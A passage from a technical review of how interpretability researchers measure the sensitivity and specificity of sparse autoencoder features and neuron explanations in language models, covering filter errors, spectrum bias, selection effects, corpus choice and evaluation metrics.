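The perfect score probably overstates the sensitivity of 1M/11480 slightly. The researchers found this feature by searching about a million features for the one with the most detections, and they scored it on the same snippets. A feature with a true sensitivity of 90% would detect every snippet in a set of 20 about 12% of the time, so a search through many good features could easily turn up a perfect score by luck. Testing 1M/11480 on newly filtered snippets would remove this bias.

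Templeton and colleagues named 1M/887839 after tourist attractions because of the texts on which it fires most strongly. But another feature in the same SAE was much better at detecting the snippets Claude rated highest for the concept, and only a search that started from the concept revealed it.

### Features that cover a concept together

A group of features might fire on all neuroscience texts even if no single feature does. Turner and colleagues inspected tokens that the highlighted features had missed by hand to see which other features fired there. Where the brain sciences feature often did not fire, they found a feature that seems to prefer tokens very close to the word "brain". Such complementary features were still somewhat specific to the original concept, particularly those from the SAE with more features. The researchers suggest that a wider SAE may divide concepts more finely.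 They compare the pattern to the Arabic features in the one-layer transformer, where a separate feature covered the "al-" that the main feature missed.

The natural measure for a group of features is the probability that at least one of them fires when the concept is present. This probability depends on how much the features overlap. Suppose two features each fire on 40 of 100 relevant snippets. Together they cover 80 snippets if they never fire on the same one, but only 40 if they fire on the same 40.

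Adding features can never lower the group's sensitivity, but it can lower its specificity. Suppose each of the two features also fires on 10 irrelevant snippets, so its specificity is 80%. If they share 30 of their 40 correct detections but none of their false alarms, the group fires on 50 relevant snippets and 20 irrelevant ones, and its specificity drops to 71%. With millions of features to choose from, a researcher could cover nearly any set of snippets by adding enough of them, so coverage alone doesn't prove that a group represents the concept.

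To see whether the misses had a pattern, Turner and colleagues plotted the 50 features with the most detections against the snippets with the highest ratings, marking where each feature fired. For tourist attractions, they included more snippets to get more variety. The marks formed vertical bands, whereas random misses would have scattered them across the chart. The researchers take this as a sign that the filter had collected several types of snippet, which the model represents in very different ways.

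This fits the idea that different features cover different parts of a concept. But the bands could also come from differences in style. A forum post, a film subtitle and a journal article differ in style as well as subject, and some of the 50 features may respond to the style. The top brain sciences feature, which seems to respond more strongly to descriptions of experiments, could be one of these. Plotting the same features on snippets in the same styles but about unrelated subjects would help separate the effect of style from that of the concept.

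### A shared concept or an incomplete dictionary

Turner and colleagues see some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but they aren't sure that this explains all the gaps. They argue that if an SAE gives a faithful and interpretable account of what happens in the model, some combination of interpretable features should account for every clear instance of a concept. They couldn't find combinations that fully did this. In the worst case, the SAE is missing some of the information in Claude 3 Sonnet.

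There is independent evidence that the SAEs are incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34M SAE. Chris Olah makes a similar argument in the same set of Anthropic updates. An SAE with 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He assumes at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which would mean at least a hundred times more features. He calls these unseen rare features a kind of "dark matter".

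Rarity only partly explains these misses, though. Neuroscience and transit are common topics, and the SAEs did learn features for them. The proteins in the axon passage may well be too rare to have their own features, but that wouldn't explain why a general neuroscience feature doesn't fire on the passage. The dictionary clearly has a feature that responds to tourist attractions, since 1M/11480 fired in every top-rated snippet. Missing knowledge is a greater worry for transit, where nobody could interpret the most responsive feature.

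Features can also carry information about something that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state would identify New York City when both fire, even though neither is specific to the city. The group measure described above would handle this case badly. It counts a detection when either feature fires, so Los Angeles would produce a false alarm.

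To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one simple classifier to tell relevant snippets from irrelevant ones using the model's original activations, and another using the SAE's reconstruction of them. If both worked equally well, the SAE would have kept the information and spread it over several features. If only the first worked well, the SAE would have lost it. A loss is quite possible, since the three SAEs are only known to explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations. As a next step, Turner and colleagues instead proposed automating the search for complementary features or inspecting features whose directions are close to those of the highlighted ones.

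### Automating the search for complementary features

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) automated such a search for models that process images. It used photographs in which people had already labelled concepts such as the colour or pattern of a bird's belly, so it didn't need a language model as a filter.

Their method builds a group one feature at a time. It first chooses the feature whose pattern of firing best matches the labels for a concept. It then sets aside the labelled images on which that feature fires and looks for the feature that best matches the remaining ones. It keeps going until a new feature no longer improves the group's F1 score, which is

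F1 = 2 × sensitivity × specificity / (sensitivity + specificity)

This score is high only if both measures are high, so the method can't succeed by adding features that fire on everything. The method also favours specificity when choosing each feature, because others in the group can fire on examples that feature misses.

Groups of up to three features consistently matched the labels better than the best single feature, which supports the idea that SAEs often divide a concept among several features. The groups still did much worse than a linear probe, a classifier trained to predict the labels from the image model's original activations. But the probe can weigh every number in the activations, while a group uses only whether each of its few features fires, so the gap doesn't show that the SAEs had lost information.

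Klotz and colleagues also measured how much of a match can arise by chance. Even an untrained SAE with random weights matched the labels better when it had more features, because more features give more chances of a lucky match. They therefore subtracted the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. They also made pairs of images that differ in a single concept, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly, and tested whether the group switched on or off with the concept. In some of the larger SAEs, the groups matched the labels better but responded less reliably to these changes. A similar test for the brain sciences features would be to remove the neuroscience from a snippet and see whether the features stop firing.

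Small, fixed groups may also be the wrong thing to look for. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, consider concepts that vary continuously, such as the time of day. In theory, an SAE can represent such a concept with a compact group of features that together describe its whole range, or with many features that each respond to one small region. In the second case, every feature would have low sensitivity to the concept as a whole, even if the full set missed nothing. They found that in practice SAEs mix the two solutions in a fragmented way, which they call dilution. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) describes dilution as changing, overlapping subsets of features, which would make it hard to find one short list that covers the concept.

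Some newer methods learn groups of directions from the start instead of single features, but a concept can still split across groups. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* cites an analysis by Jerpelea and Ananthram in which this happened to artificial concepts, with some pairs of groups capturing complementary parts of the same concept.

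## How filtering distorts the estimate

The brain sciences, transit and tourist attraction features in Claude 3 Sonnet did not fire on most of the snippets that Claude rated highly relevant to their concepts. Some of those misses may come from the measurement. A filter can admit the wrong texts or reject the right ones, and the result also depends on how researchers count firing, pick features and choose a corpus (a collection of texts). Some of these errors make a feature look less sensitive than it is, others make it look more sensitive, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is given.

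### Texts that the filter wrongly admits

Let π be the share of the kept texts that really contain the concept, s the feature's true sensitivity, and f the share of the other kept texts on which the feature fires. Then

measured sensitivity = πs + (1 − π)f

If π is 80%, s is 60% and f is 2%, the measured sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.484. The feature looks about 12 percentage points less sensitive than it is, because a fifth of the texts don't contain what it detects.

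The feature's firing rate on random text is a poor estimate of f. Texts that the filter wrongly admits usually resemble the concept, so the feature may fire on them too. If the feature fired on 70% of the wrongly admitted texts, the measured sensitivity would be 62%, slightly above the true value.

Solving the formula for s gives the correction:

s = (measured sensitivity − (1 − π)f) / π

To estimate π and f, people can read a random sample of the kept texts. If they find the concept in 160 of 200, the 95% confidence interval for π is 74% to 85%, which puts the corrected sensitivity between 57% and 65%. This range ignores the uncertainty in f, which is estimated from only the other 40 texts. A simpler method is to skip the formula and count how often the feature fires on the 160 texts that contain the concept, but the interval would then be about 15 points wide instead of 8.

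Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new test against a reference test that makes mistakes. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* names three correction methods for when the reference test's error rates are known. All three assume that the two tests are conditionally independent. For example, among people who have the disease, one test must be no more likely to miss those the other misses than to miss the rest. That assumption is doubtful for a feature and a language model, since both may depend on the same telltale words.

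If the error rates are uncertain, a researcher can repeat the correction for a range of plausible values. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation* does this for software that looks for strokes in head scans, using nine combinations of error rates for the radiologists' verdicts. For the feature with a measured sensitivity of 48.4%, a similar grid gives these corrected values:

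| | f = 2% | f = 20% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| π = 70% | 68% | 61% | 48% |
| π = 80% | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| π = 90% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

Wrongly accepted snippets distort the estimate most when the concept is rare. Suppose 320 of 160,000 snippets, or 0.2%, contain the concept. A filter that keeps all 320 and wrongly accepts only one in 1,000 of the rest adds about 160 false instances, so π, the share of accepted snippets that contain the concept, is 67%.

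### Correcting the base rate

Ratings can also supply the base rate, which the identity from the first section needs (sensitivity = specificity × firing rate / base rate). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applied to a filter, it is

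base rate = (share accepted + medical specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + medical specificity − 1)

If the language model that rates the snippets accepts 0.30% of them, recognises 90% of real instances (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 99.9% of everything else (its specificity, in the medical sense), the concept's base rate is 0.22%. With these error rates, the raw share of accepted snippets overestimates the base rate of any concept found in less than about 1% of texts. Using this inflated base rate in the identity makes the feature's calculated sensitivity too low.

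For rare concepts, small differences in the rater's accuracy can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the rater correctly rejects 99.8% of irrelevant snippets instead of 99.9%, the estimated base rate drops from 0.22% to 0.11%, and the feature's estimated sensitivity doubles. Distinguishing those two rejection rates takes thousands of human labels. Lee and colleagues find about 200 labelled examples sufficient in one case, but the rater there accepts 30% of what it reads, and the resulting interval is 10 percentage points wide.

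A poor rater also increases the variance of the corrected estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that this variance grows as 1/J², where J is Youden's index, the denominator in the formula. Halving J from 0.9 to 0.45 therefore quadruples the variance.

### How reliable model raters are

The best evidence on raters comes from research on search engines, where people have graded the relevance of thousands of passages to particular queries. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such grades with those of four small open models. When the models had to answer yes or no, they disagreed with the human grade by calling a passage relevant in 19% to 45% of cases, and by calling it irrelevant in 2% to 11%.

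The models' confidence was just as high when they were wrong. On one set of queries, Google's Gemma model had an average confidence of 98.7% when it correctly accepted a passage and 98.9% when it wrongly accepted one. Discarding low-confidence ratings would therefore do little to reduce the share of wrongly accepted passages in a filtered dataset.

Part of the problem is how little a rater learns from a short query. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, had a language model expand queries into full descriptions with criteria for what counts as relevant. They then compared how many passages four larger open models accepted on two test sets:

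| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Models given only the query | 71% | 63% |
| Models given a full description | 60% | 51% |
| Human graders | 44% | 32% |

The descriptions removed less than half of the excess, but they made the models agree with one another more. The concepts that Anthropic's researchers gave Claude were closer to short queries. One was "Transit infrastructure", which doesn't settle whether a question about tunnelling machines should count. Written criteria would be an easy improvement. Keller and colleagues also found that descriptions based on one relevant and one irrelevant passage brought a model's ratings closer to the human ones than the query alone did.

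Specialised text is even harder to grade. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NormasTCU*, asked three models to grade Brazilian legal documents that four auditors had also graded. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.32 and 0.53. Yet the models' grades often ranked 15 search systems in nearly the same order as the auditors' grades. By analogy, a filter might rank features correctly even if every sensitivity estimate is wrong. But the ranking was less reliable when Fernandes and colleagues scored the systems by precision or recall, and sensitivity is a form of recall.

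These error rates are probably too pessimistic for ordinary text. Search systems had picked out most of the passages in these studies, so even the irrelevant ones tended to be on a related subject, whereas most random snippets are plainly irrelevant. Some raters are also much better than others. With full human-written descriptions, the best model that Keller and colleagues tested reached a kappa of 0.80 on yes-or-no judgements. Because another study's error rate may not apply to a given filter, people have to label a sample of the texts that filter rated.

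### Instances that the filter rejects

A filter that rejected instances at random would only make the dataset smaller. The estimate goes wrong when the filter rejects the instances that the feature also finds difficult. Suppose 1,000 snippets contain a concept, half of them obviously and half obliquely:

| | Instances | Feature fires on | Filter keeps | Kept and firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 500 | 90% | 450 (90%) | 405 |
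| Oblique | 500 | 30% | 100 (20%) | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60% | 550 | 435 |

The true sensitivity is 60%, but on the kept snippets it is 79% (435 out of 550). Checking the kept snippets would not reveal the overestimate, because every one of them contains the concept.

Yu and colleagues found that model raters undervalue texts that address a query indirectly. They took passages that were irrelevant to a query and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", one such sentence said that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger all their lives. It answers the question without using any of its words, and most of the models gave such passages only a middling grade. When the added sentence was just the query itself, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the top grade, though two of the other models were fairly robust to this. The models also tended to give a passage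 a lower grade after the researchers shortened it without changing its meaning.

A feature, like a filter, may be biased toward a concept's usual vocabulary. For instance, one of the complementary features for brain sciences fires mainly very close to the word "brain". A filter that requires "brain" or "neuroscience" would select the texts on which such a feature is likely to fire.

Doctors know this as spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein and illustrate it with a pregnancy test. The test would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy. In another hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity of 97% when researchers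 compare hospital patients with people from a different clinic, but 72% in the general population. They also cite evidence that the effect is common in practice, from a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant link between how common a disease was and how accurate its test appeared.

*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* adds that a patient's other illnesses can lead to false negatives. The equivalent here is a snippet about several subjects. In a TopK SAE, features for the other subjects could keep the feature under test out of the top k.

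According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, some researchers prefer "effect" to "bias" because an estimate from a narrow group of patients is still valid for that group. Likewise, 79% is correct for the kind of snippet the filter keeps, but wrong if presented as the feature's sensitivity to the whole concept.

If the researchers know how often the filter keeps each kind of instance, they can correct the estimate by weighting. Dividing the 405 obvious detections by 0.9 and the 30 oblique ones by 0.2 gives 450 + 150 = 600 detections among 1,000 instances, or 60%. To learn those rates, they need instances they found without the filter, such as extracts from neuroscience journals, so they can check how many the filter rejects.

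Lowering the cut-off on the ratings is an easier check. When Anthropic's researchers did this for tourist attractions, the sensitivity of their best feature fell below 100%. A drop like this could mean that the feature misses less obvious instances or that the lower cut-off admits more irrelevant snippets. Someone has to read the added snippets to find out which.

### A concept worded too broadly

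Narrowing an explanation that is too broad raises the measured sensitivity but has a drawback. Suppose 300 of 1,000 snippets about tourist attractions describe visits and the other 700 describe history. A feature that fires on 85% of the visit snippets and 5% of the history snippets has a sensitivity of 29% for "tourist attractions" and 85% for "visits to tourist attractions".

Under the narrower explanation, however, the feature's 35 activations on histories count as false alarms, so its specificity falls from 100% to 88% if it fires nowhere else. Checking both sensitivity and specificity protects against explanations that are too narrow or too broad.

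A researcher can easily overfit an explanation to the misses. If they rewrite it to exclude every missed snippet, its measured sensitivity on the same snippets will be 100%, whatever the feature does. The new explanation needs to be tested on snippets that weren't used to write it.

### The window and the threshold

When one activation anywhere in a snippet counts as a detection, longer snippets produce more chance detections. A feature that fires independently on each token with probability 0.1% would fire at least once in 12% of 128-token snippets and 40% of 512-token snippets. Two studies that use different snippet lengths can therefore report different sensitivities for the same feature.

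Real features don't fire independently on each token. If the same feature always fired on runs of eight tokens, it would appear in only about 1.7% of 128-token snippets. It is therefore safer to run the feature on random snippets of the same length and count. Call the result b. If chance firing is as common in relevant snippets as in random ones, then

corrected sensitivity = (measured sensitivity − b) / (1 − b)

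A measured sensitivity of 50% with b at 12% becomes 43%.

Snippet boundaries can also cause false misses. A feature might fire on the name of a temple but not on the description that follows. If the snippet starts just after the name, Claude can still recognise the subject, but the activation lies outside the snippet. Checking for activations shortly before each missed snippet would show how often this happens.

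Raising the activation threshold can only lower sensitivity, but it may still be worthwhile because it can reduce activations on random text. Suppose a feature's highest value is zero in 40 of 100 relevant snippets, between 0 and 1 in another 25, and above 1 in the remaining 35. Its sensitivity is 60% at a threshold of zero and 35% at a threshold of 1. If it exceeds zero in 3% of random snippets but 1 in only 0.05%, the lower threshold finds 25 more relevant snippets but also flags 60 times as many random ones.

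Anthropic's researchers used each feature's highest activation in a snippet, and publishing such values would let readers choose their own threshold. A threshold of zero favours features that are often weakly active. To compare features, one could instead set each threshold so that every feature fires on the same share of random snippets, such as one in 1,000.

### Too few instances

If a feature fires on 18 of 30 relevant snippets, its measured sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%. The feature could plausibly miss anywhere from a quarter to more than half of instances. If it fired on 180 of 300, the interval would narrow to about 54% to 65%.

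Even these intervals are valid only if the snippets are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same document. If the 30 snippets came from 10 documents, and the feature fired on either all three snippets from a document or none, there would effectively be only 10 observations, and the interval would run from 31% to 83%. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in its comparisons of SAEs by treating the document, not the token, as the unit of sampling. The same approach would suit sensitivity, with whole documents drawn repeatedly at random from the dataset to measure how much the estimate varies.

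When a concept is rare, as with the Golden Gate Bridge, there are few instances to count, and the snippets the filter wrongly accepts can outnumber them. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 snippets would turn up fewer than two times in a search of 160,000. The same filter as before, which wrongly accepts one snippet in 1,000, would also return about 160 irrelevant snippets. If the feature has a sensitivity of 60% and fires on 2% of the irrelevant snippets, its measured sensitivity would be under 3%. The interval around that figure would be misleadingly narrow, because it would be based on more than 160 snippets.

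### Picking the best of a million features

Feature 1M/11480's perfect score on tourist attractions may have been partly luck, and luck can inflate the highest score more when a search covers more features. Suppose 10,000 features each have a true sensitivity of 70%, and their misses are independent. The chance that at least one of them fires on 29 or more of 30 snippets is 96%. A researcher who picked that feature would report a sensitivity of 97% or more, but it would fire on only about 21 of the next 30 snippets.

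Suvorikova and colleagues guard against this by using one set of documents to find the features that contribute most to the differences between their SAEs, and another set to measure those features. Splitting a dataset in half this way leaves less data for each step, which is most harmful for rare concepts. The split should be by document, since two snippets from the same article can share the details that made the feature fire.

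Searching for the most sensitive feature also favours features that fire on most texts, and using held-out texts doesn't correct this. A feature that fires in 95% of relevant snippets and 80% of random ones will rank above a feature that fires in 60% of relevant snippets and 0.5% of random ones, on both the original and the held-out texts. Dividing each feature's sensitivity by its firing rate on random snippets corrects the order, giving the first feature a score of 1.2 and the second a score of 120.

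By the identity, the ratio of sensitivity to firing rate equals specificity divided by base rate. The base rate is the same for every feature in the search, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by specificity. A feature that fires on a single relevant snippet and nothing else could therefore rank first, even though it misses every other relevant snippet. A researcher could instead subtract the firing rate on irrelevant snippets from the sensitivity, which gives Youden's index for the feature. If features fire as often on irrelevant snippets as on random ones, the first feature scores 0.15 and the second about 0.6, while a feature that fires on one relevant snippet in 500 scores almost zero.

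### The choice of corpus

*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity refers to "the individuals who have" the disease without saying which population they belong to. For a feature, the population is the corpus that the filter searches, and a different corpus can suggest a different concept.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this by looking at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had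 used only one of these sources would have had a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. They collected sets of the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, and mixed in sets of ten random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which type it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, and random directions in BERT's activation space gave patterns just as often as neurons did.

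Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset, and neighbouring sentences in a region tend to resemble one another. Some meanings were consistent across datasets. For about 2% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose, compared with 23% to 30% within a single dataset.

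The illusion may be weaker for SAE features than for BERT's neurons, because SAE features are sparser and researchers train SAEs to find meaningful directions. But a feature's sensitivity depends on the corpus even if its meaning is stable. Suppose a feature for songs fires on 90% of the mentions of songs in forum questions and 10% of those in encyclopedia articles. Its sensitivity is 74% in a corpus where four in five mentions come from forums and the rest from encyclopedia articles, and 26% if those proportions are reversed.

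Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing any interpretation on several datasets. For sensitivity, that means reporting a separate figure for each source, which also lets readers reweight the figures to match the texts they care about. Suvorikova and colleagues similarly compare SAEs separately in each context, which they define as a distribution of inputs, such as documents on one topic. They do this because two SAEs can differ more on some kinds of text than on others.

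## Neuron explanations and the choice of test texts

Anthropic's researchers selected their snippets by concept, so they also found many that did not activate the features. Researchers who test explanations of neurons have more often used texts that strongly activate the neuron, plus random texts for contrast. This mix shows whether an explanation fits the neuron's strongest activations. But it rarely includes texts that match the explanation without activating the neuron, so it shows little about sensitivity.

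### Scoring an explanation by simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. To score each explanation by simulation, GPT-4 used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real values.

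Each score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Random texts alone would make a poor test because neurons tend to activate rarely, as Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* notes. If a neuron doesn't activate on any of the texts, there is no correlation to compute.

For a sparse feature, however, the mixture mostly tests whether the simulator can tell large activations from zero, as Bricken and colleagues point out. If a feature fires on one text in 1,000, there is a 99.5% chance that it fires on none of the five random texts. The score then depends on five texts with very high activations and five with none. These texts include no weak activations and probably no misses.

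For example, Feature B from the first section fires on only 45 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a dataset of 100,000 texts. If its five strongest activations are all on harmful requests, the explanation "harmful requests" will fit them perfectly. The five random texts will include a harmful request only about 5% of the time, so the other 95% of tests would contain no evidence against the explanation.

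Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give a similar argument. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If a share n of all texts contains "2001", the chance that five random texts expose the error is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

When one text in 1,000 contains "2001", this is about 0.5%. A test set with equal numbers of "2000" and "2001" would show that the neuron misses half of what the explanation covers.

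The research group EleutherAI makes the same criticism of simulation scoring and uses the earlier "don't stop" case as its example. In its alternative, called detection, a language model judges whether whole texts match the explanation. The texts include examples from across the deciles of the feature's activations, including weaker ones, and 20 random texts on which the feature does not activate. If the concept is rare, those 20 texts will seldom contain it, so detection still has trouble finding misses.

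### Sampling weaker activations and near misses

Bricken and colleagues also scored explanations by simulation, with Claude as the simulator, but they changed the mix of texts. They divided the range from zero to a feature's highest value into intervals and sampled from each one. For each feature, Claude predicted the activations on 60 examples of nine tokens:

| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
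| From the interval with the highest activations | 6 |
| Two from each of 12 other intervals | 24 |
| Completely random | 10 |
| The feature's top activating tokens in other contexts | 20 |

The last group helps expose explanations that are too broad. For a feature that fires on "the" in texts about machine learning, this group would contain "the" in other kinds of text, where the explanation "the word 'the'" would wrongly predict activations. But these examples only contain tokens on which the feature already fires strongly, so they would not reveal that a neuroscience feature misses a passage about axons if the passage uses none of those tokens.

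Half of the 60 examples come from the activation intervals, so texts on which the feature fires are heavily overrepresented. Bricken and colleagues say that using only random texts would be the most principled approach, and they used importance scoring to offset the bias. The usual correction of this kind multiplies each text's weight by

share of its group in the dataset / share of its group in the sample

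Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of texts, and a sample contains 30 texts on which it fires and 30 on which it doesn't. The weights are 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 for the first group and 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 for the second, so each text in the second group counts 999 times as much as one in the first.

This correction removes the bias but can't add misses that the sample lacks. If the concept is rare, 30 texts that don't activate the neuron will seldom include any misses.

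A high simulation score also doesn't guarantee that a feature is worth studying. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Its features had a higher median score than those from the real transformer, partly because many fired on a single token, a behavior that is easy to explain and predict.

### Selecting texts from both sides

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations that seemed most reliable, those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. About 1,700 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, or 0.6%, had such explanations. They randomly chose 300 of these neurons and built two sets of sentences for each.

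The researchers used the neuron's explanation to choose the first set of test texts. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers counted a miss if the neuron did not activate on the word or phrase. For phrases of several tokens, they used the highest activation among the tokens.

The researchers chose the second set by searching a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires. They used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the explanation covers each string and counted those it didn't cover as false alarms. They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

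On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the instances in the first set, and the explanations covered 50% of the strings in the second. The average F1 score was 0.56. When the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the real explanations contained information about their neurons, but they were much less accurate than their simulation scores suggested.

Neurons failed to fire on some very clear instances of their explanations. A neuron explained as "four-digit years" fired on 1959 but missed 2003 in another sentence. A neuron for colour words fired on "violet" and "pink" but missed "magenta". The neuron for days of the week missed some days without "on" before them and fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", so a better explanation would have to mention the preposition. Neurons fired on 78% of instances when the explanation was about the form of words, such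 as their spelling, compared with 62% for other explanations.

Most false alarms had no clear relation to the explanation. For at least 6 of the 100 explanations the researchers inspected for such errors, the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the explanation described. For instance, a neuron explained as "small or minor changes" was about as active on big or major changes.

These rates depend on how the texts were chosen. GPT-3.5 probably listed prominent examples first, so 64% may overestimate the neurons' sensitivity to less obvious examples. The 50% figure counts every activation above zero, including weak ones that had little effect on the simulation score, so the share of strings covered by the explanation might be higher at a stricter threshold.

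Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so explanations with higher simulation scores didn't tend to be better. However, all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely.

Huang and colleagues also asked whether several neurons with similar explanations would do better together. They trained a linear classifier on the neurons' activations to detect the concept, and compared its F1 score with that of a classifier trained on random neurons:

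| Number of neurons | Neurons with the most similar explanations | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the explanations hardly mattered. The classifier can find a combination of neurons that detects a concept well, even if none of them was chosen for that concept.

A further experiment tested whether the neurons affect GPT-2 XL's output. The researchers ran the model on a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the values of some neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons that fired strongly on instances of the concept and weakly on other tokens had much more effect. Testing neurons on texts that contain the concept therefore identified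 the relevant ones better than reading explanations based on their top activations.

### Precision and recall change places

Huang and colleagues call the 64% figure precision and the 50% figure recall. As with the N2G rules, these terms describe the explanation's predictions of when the neuron will fire, so they would be swapped if the neuron were treated as the detector.

The following invented counts for 10,000 texts match their two averages:

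| | Explanation covers the text | Explanation doesn't cover it | Total | Rate along the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 320 | 320 | 640 | 320/640 = 50% |
| Neuron silent | 180 | 9,180 | 9,360 | |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | |
| Rate down the column | 320/500 = 64% | | | |

Huang and colleagues define precision as the share of texts covered by the explanation that activate the neuron, which is the neuron's sensitivity (the 64%). They define recall as the share of the neuron's activations that the explanation covers, which is the neuron's specificity (the 50%). F1 is the same whichever rate is called precision, because it treats the two alike.

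In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use the same definitions as Huang and colleagues, but usually count a neuron as active only at its highest values. They call the view behind these definitions "simulation" and the detector's view "classification", and note that papers on neurons use both. When EleutherAI describes simulation scoring as "biased toward recall", it means the explanation's recall, so the score favours specificity over sensitivity.

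### Why one rate is not enough

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the correct explanation is "pet". They compare "pet" with other explanations using both rates and intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

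| Explanation | Sensitivity (their precision) | Specificity (their recall) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Cat | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Sensitivity alone can't distinguish "pet" from the narrower "dog" and "cat", since the neuron fires on every dog and every cat, and specificity alone can't distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal". Many studies with human raters measure only specificity, because the raters then need to see only inputs that strongly activate the neuron. Such studies will tend to accept explanations that are too broad.

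Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests to find metrics that avoid both errors, and applied them to 18 metrics. The missing-labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until the concept has twice as many, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

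They ran the tests on real neurons in vision and language models, and on simulated ideal neurons that fire exactly when the concept is present. The table shows the share of cases in which the score fell, with the share for ideal neurons in brackets.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (their recall) | 98.7% (100%) | 0% (0%) | No |
| Sensitivity (their precision) | 45.7% (0%) | 99.8% (100%) | No |
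| Accuracy | 23.8% (60%) | 70.4% (69.7%) | No |
| F1 | 93.7% (100%) | 99.8% (100%) | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% (100%) | 99.8% (100%) | Yes |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% (100%) | 99.9% (100%) | Yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% (100%) | 60.3% (43.6%) | No |

Removing labels at random doesn't change sensitivity on average. For real neurons, sensitivity rises by chance in some cases and falls in others, which explains the 45.7%. Accuracy fails because it counts as a success every text where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. If a concept occurs in one text in 10,000, doubling its labels changes an ideal neuron's accuracy by only 0.0001.

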